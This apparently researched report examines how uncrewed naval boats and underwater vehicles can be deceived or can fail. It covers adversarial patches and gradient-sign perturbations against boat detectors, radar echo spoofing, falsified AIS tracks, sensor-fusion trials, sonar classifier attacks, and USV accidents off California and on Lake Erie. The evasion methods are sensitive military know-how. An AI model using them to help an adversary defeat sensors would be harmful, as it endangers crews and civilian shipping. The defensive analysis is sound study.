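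Clark thinks armed boats can be useful even without a reliable link to shore. In his and Dan Patt's plan for defending Taiwan, boats and underwater drones wait near likely landing beaches. Once operators activate them, they act as a moving minefield, attacking troop ships and escorts that enter Taiwan's territorial waters. The drones coordinate by local radio because China would probably jam the link to shore. Clark argues that treating them like mines keeps the software simple and makes it easier to comply with the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

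The comparison with mines works best in a small area that civilian ships have left, for a few hours after a human has decided that an invasion is under way. It is much weaker in a strait that is still open to trade, where the software has to tell a warship from a ferry each time. A navy can limit the permission to attack by place, time and type of target, and have it expire if the communication link doesn't return. However, expiry gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, since doing so may save its ships.

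The opposite rule, which lets a boat attack without approval once it loses contact, has a worse flaw. Enemy jamming or an ally's satellite outage would then determine when human supervision ends. Clark also expects China to use decoy ships against such a force, and a boat that is out of contact can't send an image for a person to check.

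## Can a vessel's cameras, radar and identification signals be deceived?

A boat that has lost contact with its operators must rely on its own sensors to tell what is around it. An adversary can deceive all the main sensors, but some more easily than others. Disguised attack boats and AIS identification signals for nonexistent ships have appeared in real conflicts. Researchers have paid more attention to printed patterns that confuse image-recognition software, but in a 2026 test on pictures of attack boats, the patterns worked in fewer than a third of attempts. Most of the evidence on deceiving cameras and radar comes from stored images and simulations.

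### How a small change fools an image model

An image model has millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how far the model's output for an image x is from the correct label y. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that gives a high loss even though the change δ is small:

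maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The simplest method calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. It then shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Ordinary camera noise of the same size does far less harm than an attacker's changes. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million values. Suppose each affects the loss equally. Random noise raises the loss at some values and lowers it at others, so the effects mostly cancel out, and the total is only about 1,100 (the square root of 1.2 million) times the effect of a single value. The attacker's changes all push the loss in the same direction, so their total is about 1.2 million times that effect.

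This calculation requires the model itself, which an attacker might copy from a captured boat. Without it, the attacker can design the change on a similar model and hope it also works on the real one.

Changing individual pixels also requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. An adversarial patch avoids this, because the attacker can print it and attach it to an object. The patch covers only a small part of the picture, but it may change the pixels there drastically.

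An attacker can disguise a boat without a model or a computer. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, a Duke University study, Reifschneider (2026) notes that explosive boats used by the Houthis in Yemen have carried dummies that make them look crewed. Some were fishing boats of the kind that work along that coast every day.

### Distance, spray, glare and motion

A patch must cover enough pixels in the image for its pattern to show. Reifschneider attacked only boats that measured at least 32 pixels on their shorter side. A typical patch spanned 35% of that side, or about 11 pixels on the smallest boats. With a camera that has 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, a boat standing 1.5 metres out of the water is 32 pixels high at about 170 metres, and smaller beyond that. A zoom lens would give the same detail from farther away but cover less of the horizon.

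A pattern calculated to deceive a camera in one clear view may fail when motion blur, glare, spray or waves change how it appears. Motion blur averages neighbouring pixels, which merges the light and dark parts of a fine pattern. Glare drives pixels to the camera's maximum value, which erases the differences between them. Spray covers parts of the pattern, and waves can hide the lower hull. An attacker can instead optimise the pattern over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, but it will usually work less well in any particular view than a pattern made for that view.

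Bad conditions can also help the attacker by making the detector worse. In Reifschneider's simulations, severe glare and spray raised the share of patched boats that went undetected by up to 22 percentage points, while a rough sea made little difference. Distance, rotation, motion blur and a low camera angle sometimes hid boats that had no patch. Reifschneider left those pictures out of the patch's success rate, because counting them would attribute the effect of the conditions to the patch. The patches were designed and tested under the same simulated conditions, which probably favoured the attacker.

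### Patches on pictures of attack boats

Reifschneider trained three detectors on 25,262 vessel pictures, only 261 of them from the USV set. On shore-view test pictures without patches, the detectors found 91–96% of the USVs. With patches added, the detectors missed some of the boats they had previously found.

| What the attacker had | Boats hidden |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 18–23% |
| Another model of the same family | 18–29% |
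| Only a different type of model | 5–8% |

Each rate comes from 33 to 37 pictures, so the difference between the first two rows means little. The drop in the last row is more informative because it roughly matches the situation of an adversary who has never seen a navy's software.

Reifschneider also tried to make the detectors label a hostile boat as a fishing or recreational boat, but all 420 attempts failed. The attempts reused the same few dozen pictures, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent attempts would be. Zero successes in 420 independent attempts would put the true success rate very likely below 1%, while zero successes on 35 independent pictures would only rule out rates above about 8%. Reifschneider cites an experiment on cars in which patches made a detector report a bus in more than 90% of trials. The boat result therefore doesn't show that relabelling is impossible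 at sea.

Radar can help a defender detect a boat hidden from the camera, but it may not help when the boat is misidentified. If a patch hides a boat from the camera, the radar still tracks it, and software can raise an alarm because the camera shows nothing there. If the boat is classified as a fishing boat from the camera image and as a small vessel from the radar data, the software finds no mismatch. A disguised hull can cause this misidentification without any attack on the software.

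### Comparing how a boat looks with how it moves

Reifschneider defends against disguise by checking whether a boat moves like others of its apparent type, using a camera to identify the type and radar to track the boat's movement. PercepGuard, an earlier method for self-driving cars, used the same camera to identify an object and measure its motion, so an attack on the camera could corrupt both the identification and the motion measurement.

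The software applies two limits to each type of boat. One is on its speed and the other on its closing rate, which is how fast its distance from the protected site shrinks. For a boat whose course is an angle φ away from the direct line to the site,

closing rate = speed × cos φ.

For recreational boats, the limits are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Reifschneider chose them so that each check would flag about 5% of harmless approaches in a separate dataset. The closing-rate limit can be much lower because recreational boats often pass a site quickly, but few head straight for it at that speed.

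There are no public tracks of real USV attacks to test this on, so Reifschneider built artificial ones from AIS tracks of ordinary vessels off the United States, recorded in the first week of June 2023. Each artificial track followed a vessel's actual approach up to a chosen distance from a berth or anchorage, then switched to a simulated attack run. The software checked the track every minute. Any alarm before the switch counted as false, because the vessel was still harmless.

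The table shows the share of attack runs each check flagged when the boats looked recreational and started within 4 nautical miles of the site.

| Attack run | Speed check | Closing-rate check | Either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots, direct | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| 15 knots, direct | 12% | 94% | 93% |
| 20 knots, direct | 12% | 95% | 94% |
| 30 knots, direct | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line | 11% | 27% | 27% |
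| 30 knots, 70 degrees off the direct line | 99% | 27% | 99% |

(The last column is sometimes a point lower than the one before it because it includes a run that the closing-rate check could not score.)

A boat that approaches at 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line closes at only 10 knots, so it stays within both limits. Even the 27% in that row overstates detection, because many of those alarms came from the harmless part of the track. When such runs began 12 nautical miles out, the two checks together flagged one of 30. Staying below the closing-rate limit slows the attacker, who needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from 6 nautical miles, but the defender may not get those minutes as warning. When the boat turned straight towards the site for the last mile, the software usually flagged it, with a median of half a minute to spare.

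The combined checks also flagged 37 of 757 harmless approaches (4.9%). Recreational boats accounted for 31 of these false alarms in only 253 approaches, a rate of 12.3%. If 100 recreational boats approached on the same day as one disguised boat making a direct run at 20 knots, the guards would probably have about 13 alarms to investigate, one of them real. If there were one such attack for every 10,000 recreational approaches, they would have to deal with about 1,230 false alarms for each attack. The closing-rate check alone flagged 31% of the harmless boats that came close enough to serve as the basis for a replay.

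People without such software may not do better. Reifschneider cites a simulated security-camera watch in which two-thirds of the operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching.

The Duke study models shore cameras guarding a fixed site, with patches added digitally and AIS tracks used in place of radar. It also assumes the software always matches the camera's boat to the right radar track, which is hard in a crowded harbour. Real radar loses small boats and mixes them up, and many small boats are missing from the data because they carry no AIS. A USV could apply the same checks to boats that approach it, but its own movement would change their closing rates, so its owner would need to set new limits. Reifschneider thinks the results justify testing the checks with real radar, but not deploying them.

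### False radar echoes

The Duke study assumes that an attacker cannot falsify the radar's measurements. That is reasonable for the speed of a solid boat in plain view, but radar can also show things that aren't there. It measures distance from the time an echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

If a device receives a radar pulse and sends a copy back 10 microseconds late, the radar shows an object 1.5 km behind the device. The copy can also be strong, because the device transmits with its own power and its signal weakens only with the square of distance. An ordinary echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. However, the false object normally appears in the same direction as the device, so a second radar some distance away would place it somewhere else.

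An adversary can also deceive radar with a metal reflector. Small boats often carry these to show up on larger ships' radar, but a reflector on a buoy can make the buoy look like a much bigger object.

A third way to deceive a vessel is through its own network. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) describes malicious software that alters the radar picture on its way to the display, without access to the radar workstation. The software can also generate matching false data for other navigation equipment, so comparing the instruments would not expose it. The study proposes monitoring the network for such changes. It also describes a 2017 case in which security consultants gained access to a ship's radar workstation and deleted targets from the display.

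There is little public evidence of radar deception in real operations. The review *Maritime Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that academic demonstrations usually take place in simulated environments. One of the attacks it covers makes network tampering look like jamming by another ship, which could lead a navy to blame the wrong vessel. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an EU maritime security centre warned in March 2026 that interference in the Gulf had affected radar as well as satellite navigation, but it does not explain how.

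### Ships that don't exist

AIS identification signals are easier to falsify than radar, because a transmitter sends whatever identity and position its user gives it. On 22 November 2026, ship-tracking sites showed an Iranian tanker called the Khat Shekan starting to leave the Gulf, and by the next day it seemed to have passed the American blockade. Analysts think the position is very likely false and the ship may not exist. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found no permanent ship number or earlier voyages for the vessel, and several other tracking services did not list it.

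The effect of false identification data on a USV depends on where the data enter. A false message sent by radio reaches the receivers of nearby vessels and can make a USV turn to avoid a ship that isn't there. A false record added to an internet service misleads people ashore, but it affects the USV only if the USV gets its traffic picture from that service. The published account of the Khat Shekan doesn't establish which of these happened.

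A larger set of false tracks probably came through internet services. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* identified suspicious tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. Satellite images confirmed 15 cases in which no ship was at the reported position. Supposedly, only shore stations had received the messages, and one in Poland was more than 300 miles from the ship it reported, far beyond normal range. Global Fishing Watch doesn't know how the false data entered the system but concluded that the data did not directly compromise collision avoidance at sea.

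False vessel tracks could have caused a confrontation in June 2021, when they showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to Russian-occupied Sevastopol. The ship was docked in Odesa, where witnesses and a live webcam could confirm its presence. An uncrewed surface vessel far from port may have no such witnesses, so its owner might have only the vessel's own records to disprove a claim that it had entered foreign waters.

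One possible defence is to identify the transmitter from its signal instead of trusting the identity in the message. Small imperfections in a transmitter's components distort every signal it sends, even when the message gives a false identity. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, using signals recorded over 13 days on the Bosphorus. Their software learned the signal patterns of known ships, then scored a series of 50 messages, raising the score when a message looked unusual and lowering it when one looked typical.

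At least ten days after learning the patterns, the software detected 88.8% of unknown transmitters and raised false alarms for 5.3% of known ones. The researchers had to reset the alarm threshold using recent genuine traffic to get this result, as the old threshold would have given a false-alarm rate of 20.9%. Ships under way send a message every 2 to 10 seconds, so collecting 50 messages takes between 100 seconds and more than eight minutes.

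The unknown transmitters in this test were 31 vessels whose patterns the software had not learned. An alarm therefore can't distinguish a forger from an honest ship that is new to the software, and a USV in a distant strait would meet many such ships. The method is more useful when a message claims to come from a ship whose pattern the software has learned. The software can then compare the signal with that ship's pattern alone, and in the test this comparison separated false claims from genuine ones almost perfectly. Abdul Razak and colleagues did not test an attacker who imitates the pattern itself. The method also would not help when a genuine ship broadcasts a wrong position because of false GNSS signals, as happened in March 2026, when Schuler reported ships appearing to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz.

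### The Plymouth trials of sensor fusion

In 2023 researchers at the University of Plymouth reported attacks on the AI of real maritime autonomous systems. Several worked, with consequences of varying severity, but their effects differed from those in the laboratory. The group then developed a method for red teams to find such weaknesses. Its paper *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tests sensor fusion as a defence.

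The data came from Bauza, an experimental USV that operators usually control from shore. Between 2022 and 2024 the researchers recorded its camera, radar, chart and AIS displays in a test area off Plymouth. They trained three small image detectors, one each for the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS symbols on the screen. Each detector assigns a confidence score between 0 and 1 to every contact it finds.

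The fusion software then makes three checks. It looks for the same contact in another sensor, compares the positions, and compares the ship's size according to AIS with the size of its radar echo. Each check adds a fixed amount to the confidence if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails:

final confidence = initial confidence ± d₁ ± d₂ ± d₃.

The software sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. For example, if every adjustment is 0.3, a false contact that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks ends at 0.

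Walter and colleagues also ran demonstrations at sea, but the figures below come from controlled tests on recorded scenes. They added the false radar echoes to the images, so no transmitter had to deceive a real radar. "Loss" is the average squared difference between the software's confidence that a contact is real and the true value, which is 0 for a false contact. A lower loss therefore means that the software had less confidence in false contacts.

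| Attack | Loss without fusion | Loss with fusion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels that create false radar and AIS contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch that creates a false contact in the camera picture | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

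The paper's summary gives these results as reductions of "up to 35%" and "up to 100%", which readers could easily mistake for the share of attacks that fusion stopped. In the first row, average confidence in the false contacts fell only from 0.69 to 0.54. The detectors report anything above 0.3 by default, so they would still have treated many of the false contacts as real. JPEG compression, which blurs fine detail, worked better against this attack, lowering confidence by 0.195. Walter and colleagues object that compression gave more variable results, that it can erase small distant vessels, and that others have designed attacks that survive it.

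Fusion probably did less well here because the attack raised the confidence of the radar and AIS detectors together, so their false contacts could support each other. The attack also depends on this system reading AIS and radar from pictures of a screen, which is unusual. A boat that processes AIS messages directly as data has no such picture to alter.

The 100% reductions mean that the software gave the false contacts no confidence. The patch fooled only the camera's detector, and neither radar nor AIS showed anything there. Retraining the detector with 197 examples of patches reduced the loss only to 0.199. The attack in this test created false boats, so the test doesn't show how well fusion works against a patch that hides a real one.

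Fusion helped much less with three or five false contacts than with one, and the loss was far higher. These results seem to conflict with Walter and colleagues' argument that more contacts give the system more information to check. Some of the false radar and AIS contacts may have been close together by chance and confirmed each other.

Red-team testing also found a coordinated attack that fooled a basic version of the fusion system. The attackers combined a false AIS message with a small real object, such as a buoy, at the same position. All three sensors reported something there, and the basic system accepted it as a ship. Walter and colleagues therefore added the size check, since a buoy's radar echo is too small for a tanker. But the check can't expose a false message that describes a vessel as small as the object, and a radar reflector could make the object look larger.

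Fusion also improved the scores of genuine contacts in 300 scenes without an attack, where the loss fell from 0.171 to 0.121. However, the errors became more spread out, and at least one was so large that the confidence in a genuine contact must have been below 0.23. Such a low score could be dangerous if the contact were a fishing boat with no AIS and a weak radar echo. Fusion increased processing time modestly, from 0.10 to about 0.28 seconds. A boat at 20 knots travels 3 metres in 0.28 seconds.

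### When a second sensor makes deception easier

Whether extra sensors make a boat safer depends on what its software does when they disagree. Suppose an adversary can fool a camera in 20% of attempts and a radar in 20%, and the two failures are independent. An attack on both then succeeds 36% of the time if fooling either sensor is enough to mislead the software, but only 4% of the time if both must be fooled.

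| Rule for accepting a contact | Chance of inventing a boat | Chance of hiding a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 20% | 20% |
| Camera and radar must both detect it | 4% | 36% |
| Either one is enough | 36% | 4% |

If a contact counts as real only when both sensors detect it, an adversary can hide a boat by fooling either one, so adding a second sensor makes hiding easier. For collision avoidance, it is therefore safer to accept a contact from either sensor, since an unnecessary turn usually does less harm than a collision. But if a boat avoids every possible contact, an adversary could use a few false AIS ships to block its route or push it towards shallow water. Before an attack, it is safer to require both sensors to agree.

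The benefit also disappears if one attack alters the data from both sensors. Suppose malicious software on the boat's network does this and succeeds in 20% of attempts. Both chances are then 20% under every rule, the same as with the camera alone. Separate sensors protect a boat better if their data also travel by separate routes.

More sensors may not help against plain disguise, because a converted fishing boat is really there and looks like a fishing boat. Only its behaviour, or a closer look, might reveal that it carries explosives. The Plymouth system leaves such judgements to a remote operator, showing them the lowered confidence without blocking the contact. A boat that has lost its link to the operator needs its own rule for low-confidence contacts, such as slowing down and keeping its distance while it collects more data.

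## Can the software that interprets sonar be deceived?

An underwater vehicle relies mostly on sonar, because murky water can limit a camera's range to a few metres. Much of the software that labels sonar images is adapted from software for ordinary photographs, and small calculated changes to the data can mislead it as badly as they mislead the photo software. Researchers have so far shown this only on stored data and in simulation. At sea, a simple decoy that resembles a mine on sonar is probably a more serious problem.

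### From an echo to a label

Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and records the echoes. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the vehicle. In their survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) explain that high frequencies in active sonar show finer detail but low frequencies reach farther. A side-scan sonar sends pulses to both sides of the vehicle and builds a picture of the seabed line by line as the vehicle moves forward.

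Suppose an AUV passes 10 metres above the seabed, and a mine half a metre high lies 40 metres to one side. The echo comes back after about 55 milliseconds. The mine reflects more sound than the mud around it, so it shows up as a bright spot. It also blocks the sound from reaching the seabed behind it, which leaves a dark shadow with a length of

mine's height × distance to the side / (vehicle's height − mine's height) = 0.5 × 40 / 9.5 ≈ 2.1 metres.

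The software cuts out the part of the picture that contains the bright spot and the shadow, and classifies it. Early programs measured features chosen by engineers, such as the geometry of the bright spot and shadow, according to *Mine-JEPA* (2026), a paper on mine classification. Newer ones use neural networks that learn their own features, often from ordinary photographs first and then from sonar images. The network gives each possible label a score, such as 0.8 for a mine and 0.2 for a rock. If the score for a mine is above a set threshold, the vehicle records the position or goes back for a closer look. Otherwise, the vehicle carries on, and that spot may never be checked again.

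Passive sonar identifies vessels by their noise. A four-bladed propeller that turns twice a second produces a tone at 8 hertz, and the engines and pumps add other tones. The software turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. A steady tone appears as a line. A neural network then labels the spectrogram, much as it would a photograph, as "tanker" or "tug", for example.

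### How the same object can look different

When the vehicle is 20 metres above the seabed, the same mine casts a shadow only about 1 metre long, as a half-buried mine does when the vehicle is at 10 metres. A model trained on images from one height may therefore misjudge images from another. Aubard and colleagues recommend using the same sonar frequency and height on missions as in the training data, and warn that differences between sonar brands can also mislead a model.

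Sonar models also have few examples to learn from. *A Novel Context-Adaptive Fusion of Shadow and Highlight Regions* (2025) describes a real-world dataset with 385 wrecks and 36 drowning victims. Reifschneider, by comparison, had more than 25,000 pictures to train the camera-based boat detectors.

Bad weather can make detection much less reliable, even without an adversary. In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) tested software that detects harbour walls in side-scan images from an AUV in the Portuguese port of Leixões. The software found 82% of the labelled areas in clean images, but only 59% in images taken while the vehicle was at the surface in windy weather. Both sets used the same sonar and frequency, although the second covered a longer range.

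Software that interprets passive sonar may also fail to recognise a ship it has learned when the recording conditions change. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) compares spectrograms of one passenger ship, the Minho Uno, recorded under different conditions, and the patterns differ.

### Decoys and disguised mines

A decoy can deceive software that is working properly. If someone drops an object with the size, shape and hardness of a mine, the sonar measures it correctly and it is reasonable for the software to classify it as a mine. Sonar decoys are much older than neural networks. In the Second World War, German submarines released canisters that produced clouds of bubbles, which returned an echo to the ships hunting them. A decoy can also deceive passive sonar by playing a vessel's noise.

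An adversary may instead try to hide a real mine by shaping it like a rock or laying it where mud will partly cover it. These methods require no knowledge of the vehicle's software, can work against many different models, and can also deceive a person looking at the same sonar image.

The usual remedy is to look again from a different direction, at a different frequency or with a camera. Low-frequency sound, for example, penetrates soft seabeds better, so it may reveal a buried object. But looking again takes time, and the adversary may be trying to cause a delay.

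### Calculated changes to stored sonar data

Adversarial examples also work on sonar images. Most methods for creating them come from research on photographs and ignore how sonar images form. Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023), in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, designed one around a standard model of how a rough surface reflects. In its simplest form, this model says that

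brightness ∝ sound reaching the seabed × reflectivity × cos(angle of arrival).

Their method splits a stored image into three such parameters and calculates how to change each to increase the classifier's error. It then builds a new image from the changed values, so the alterations look more like differences in the seabed than random specks.

The researchers tested this on ResNet-101, a common image-recognition network that they describe as well trained, using their own dataset of side-scan images in three categories. A single round of changes to the images reduced its accuracy to 7.31%, and repeated rounds reduced it to zero. Guessing among three equally common categories would be right a third of the time. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded about 97% of the time. Training the classifier on altered images made it more robust.

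Although the method uses physics, the attack changes a file. To reproduce it at sea, an adversary would have to alter the slope or material of the seabed point by point. Even then, the deception would probably work only on a vehicle that passed at the expected height and in the expected direction.

Passive sonar models are also vulnerable, some much more than others. In *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) altered spectrograms of ship noise and tested four networks on them. With the smallest change they tried, one network still classified 84.5% correctly, while another, designed for underwater sound, classified only 15.9% correctly. When they doubled the size of the change, these figures fell to 62.4% and 0.5%.

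### Why an attack on a file may fail in the water

Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, distinguish between an adversary who can edit the data a model receives and one who can only act on the sensor's surroundings. Their study, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated the second, harder case. A submarine tries to pass a listening station while another source in the water emits a sound calculated to mislead the station's classifier. The sound reduced the accuracy of the three networks tested from 96–98% to almost zero.

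The simulation gave the adversary great advantages. It had complete knowledge of the classifier, nothing moved, and the vessels emitted pure tones. The water was a flat square 100 metres across with no surface or seabed to produce echoes. Bassett and colleagues also calculated a separate interfering sound to suit each recording and its background noise, which a real adversary couldn't know in advance. They leave the design of sounds that are effective regardless of the noise to future work.

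Timing would also be a problem, because the interfering sound has to combine with the submarine's noise in the intended way when both reach the station. Over 3 km, a 0.1% change in the speed of sound along one of the paths shifts the arrival by 2 milliseconds. That is half a cycle of a 250 hertz tone, so a sound meant to strengthen the tone would weaken it. In the simulation, the submarine's noise travelled only about 80 metres, and the same change would have shifted it by about 0.05 milliseconds. Omeke and colleagues note that a model of an underwater sound channel can go out of date within minutes as temperatures change. Near shipping routes, ship noise also dominates the range from 10 to 1,000 hertz, which includes all the tones in the simulation.

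Such an attack may still be possible despite these obstacles. An adversary could look for a sound that works under many conditions, as designers of camera patches do, but the sound would probably have to be louder and easier to notice. The simulation shows that, in principle, an attack needs no access to the vehicle's computer.

Aubard and colleagues' survey found only four papers up to 2024 on adversarial attacks against sonar models, including those by Ma, Jiang and Yu and by Feng and colleagues. All four used digital changes. No replications or stronger tests appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. No public sea trial appears to have shown a calculated sound or object making an underwater vehicle mislabel a mine or a vessel, though navies may have run such trials in secret.

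### What retraining gains and loses

A common defence is to attack a model, add the altered images to its training data with the correct labels, and train it further. *ROSAR* tested this defence on the harbour-wall detector. One attack slightly changed every pixel. Another darkened some horizontal lines to imitate the black lines that appear when waves lift the sonar out of the water. For each detection, the researchers searched for the smallest change that made the model fail.

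The table shows the effect of retraining on images in which the attack had altered every pixel. The test images themselves contained no attack.

| Test images | Areas found before | Areas found after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (148 images) | 82% | 54% | 76 | 15 |
| At the surface in wind (98 images) | 59% | 37% | 28 | 0 |
| In a storm (551 images) | 74% | 53% | 143 | 32 |

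The average change needed to make the model fail rose by almost half, from 1.07% of each pixel's value to 1.57%, but a 1.57% change would still be hard to see. Retraining on darkened lines raised the average tolerance for darkening from about 7% to 10%. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 1.85%" matches the rise in median tolerance for darkened lines, from 4.56% to 6.41%, and could easily be mistaken for a gain in detection accuracy.

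The researchers interpret the drop in false alarms as a sign of more reliable detections. But of the 248 labelled areas in the clean images, the retrained model missed about 69 more than the original model did, while it raised 61 fewer false alarms. Its average precision, a measure that covers many confidence thresholds, rose slightly from 0.64 to 0.68. Operators might therefore recover some of the missed areas by accepting less confident detections, though this would also cause more false alarms.

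The measured tolerance may also be higher than the true tolerance. The researchers assumed that a model could withstand a given change if the attack failed to fool it within two minutes, but a longer search or a better attack might succeed.

### Detecting unfamiliar sounds

A classifier trained only on cargo ships, tankers and tugs has to give a passenger ship one of those labels, and it may do so with high confidence. Software that could detect sounds unlike any in its training data would be safer.

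In *Novelty Detection in Underwater Acoustic Environments for Maritime Surveillance*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could flag an unfamiliar type of vessel as unknown. They used recordings of four types and left one out of the training data at a time. The software runs each ten-second clip through a neural network several times, with different parts of the network switched off at random. The scores should vary more between runs when the sound is unfamiliar. The software then compares the pattern of scores with the usual pattern for each known type, and a large difference suggests an unknown sound.

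On DeepShip, a public collection of ship noise, the software gave an unknown clip a higher novelty score than a known one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 95% of the unknown clips, it also had to flag 77% of the known ones. At that rate, a vehicle that heard only known ships for an hour would raise about 277 false alarms. Requiring a higher novelty score before flagging a clip would reduce the false alarms, but the software would mislabel more unknown vessels.

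The results were worse on ShipsEar, a smaller collection from shallow water and ports in Spain. The method ranked clips correctly 60% of the time there and had to flag 80% of the known clips to catch 95% of the unknown ones. On DeepShip, it did slightly better than treating a low top score as a warning. That simpler approach ranked clips correctly 71% of the time and flagged 81% of the known ones. Kim and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee good performance when known types of vessel sound substantially different from the training recordings.

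The test used ordinary ships that the software had not been trained on, so it doesn't show how well the method detects deliberate deception. A decoy designed to sound familiar, such as one that plays a recording of a known tanker, would be especially hard to catch this way.

### Missed mines and false alarms

How sensitive a mine detector should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Omeke and colleagues put the cost of a research vessel at $20,000 to $50,000 a day. If checking a false alarm takes such a vessel and its AUV half an hour, it costs up to about $1,000. Suppose that a missed mine has a 10% chance of hitting a ship and would cause $100 million of damage. The expected loss is then $10 million, before counting any deaths, and a second look is worth its cost if

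chance that the object is a mine > 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01%.

By this calculation, the vehicle should check almost everything that looks even slightly like a mine. The retrained harbour detector would be a poor choice for mine hunting if it performed the same way there. It would save about 30 hours of checking by raising 61 fewer false alarms, but it would miss 69 more mines.

High sensitivity is hard to sustain because false alarms take time to check. Checking a thousand of them at half an hour each would occupy one vehicle for three weeks, and a navy may need to reopen a strait within days. An adversary can add to the delay by scattering cheap decoys among a few real mines. Better software doesn't help much if the decoys look like mines, but more vehicles can share the work.

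If an armed vehicle uses passive sonar to choose its targets, however, a false alarm could mean an attack on a civilian ship. The software should therefore need much stronger evidence before it labels a vessel as hostile.

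## How do these vehicles go wrong without an attack?

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats off California within about a month, and no published account blames an adversary for either. They attracted a lot of attention, but there is little public evidence about their causes. In a less dramatic accident on Lake Erie in 2024, a research vessel and a pleasure boat collided, and the software did what its operator had set it to do. This case is more informative because federal investigators published their findings in October 2026.

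### Two accidents off California

The first accident happened on 23 June 2025 in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of the harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a preliminary Navy finding that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when the outlet asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

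The second accident, in July, became public through a Reuters investigation, published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). Reuters obtained videos in which one boat lies still and another hits its starboard side, vaults over the deck and crashes back into the water. Reuters checked the videos with two sources and against terrain imagery, file pictures and the name on a hull, GARC-096. From the footage, The Maritime Executive thought the idle boat was a Saronic Corsair. The boat that hit it appeared to be a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat from BlackSea Technologies. Just before the impact, it had struck a wave and ridden up out of the water.

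An unnamed source with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Two other unnamed sources said the Pentagon had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controls some of the boats. The fact that the pause followed the accidents does not prove that this software was at fault.

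The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon did not answer questions about their cause and described its testing as "competitive and iterative". L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy does not appear to have published a finding on either accident. It is therefore unknown whether the GARC detected the idle boat, whether its collision avoidance was on, or whether a person was steering.

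The GARC's later record is mixed. One of the boats became inoperable during a test in the Middle East in early 2026, according to a source cited in another Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post and Al-Monitor (2026) both carried. The report also revealed that the US had deployed uncrewed boats in the conflict with Iran. In July the Navy held its first live-fire exercise with the GARC, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026).

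### The collision on Lake Erie

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat travelling at about 20 knots hit an uncrewed research vessel off Monroe, Michigan. The research vessel, a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48 shaped like a surfboard, belonged to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, and was holding its position. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. The uncrewed vessel broke up and fouled one of the boat's propellers.

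The USV was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it returned to preset waypoints by itself whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) from its station, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). It could not assess traffic, avoid it or sound a warning, according to Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the remote pilot responsible for the vessel was working from home and that its navigation cameras and video recording were off.

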